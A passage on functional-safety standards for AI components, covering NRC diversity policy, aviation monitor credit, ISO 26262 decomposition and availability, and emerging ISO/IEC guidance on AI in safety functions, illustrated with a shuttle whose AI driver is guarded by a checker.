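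US policy on diversity became more flexible in 2023, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that applicants could use risk analysis to justify their level of defence in depth, including designs without a diverse automatic backup for a safety function. But NRC staff remain cautious about attempts to measure diversity. An NRC-sponsored study from 2010 offers a way to score a system's diversity, but the staff's guidance warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only justification.

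In civil aviation, a strong monitor and backup can justify a lower assurance level for the primary, but Fenn and colleagues point out that an applicant can claim this credit only once. If the applicant has already lowered an AI component's level because another aircraft system can replace its function, a monitor inside the component cannot justify lowering it again.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar rule called decomposition. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Its 2018 edition allows a designer to meet a grade D requirement with two independent elements developed to grade B, or with one element at grade D and another developed under ordinary quality management, with no safety grade. The second option is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position, since the shuttle's checker would have to meet the whole safety requirement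 and the AI driver none of it.

Both options require an analysis of dependent failures, and neither relaxes the targets for random hardware faults. If the analysis finds a shared cause that can defeat both elements, the designer has to deal with that cause or give up the lower grades, even if the elements were developed separately.

ISO 26262 also gives guidance on availability for fail-operational functions, which must keep working after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form and for a limited time. Steering assistance on a bend is one example. A needless stop that only delays passengers does not create a safety requirement for availability. The shuttle's 1% limit on lost time would therefore come from its operator or contract, while the rule against stopping on the level crossing would be a safety requirement.

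These rules predate the widespread use of learned models in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods both for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements an assessor could enforce.

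ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its proposed second part covers the same two arrangements and includes guidance on architectures. The third part will contain examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. An assessor who has to judge a learned monitor before the specification is complete can take ideas from the draft, but still has to decide how much evidence of separate failure is enough.
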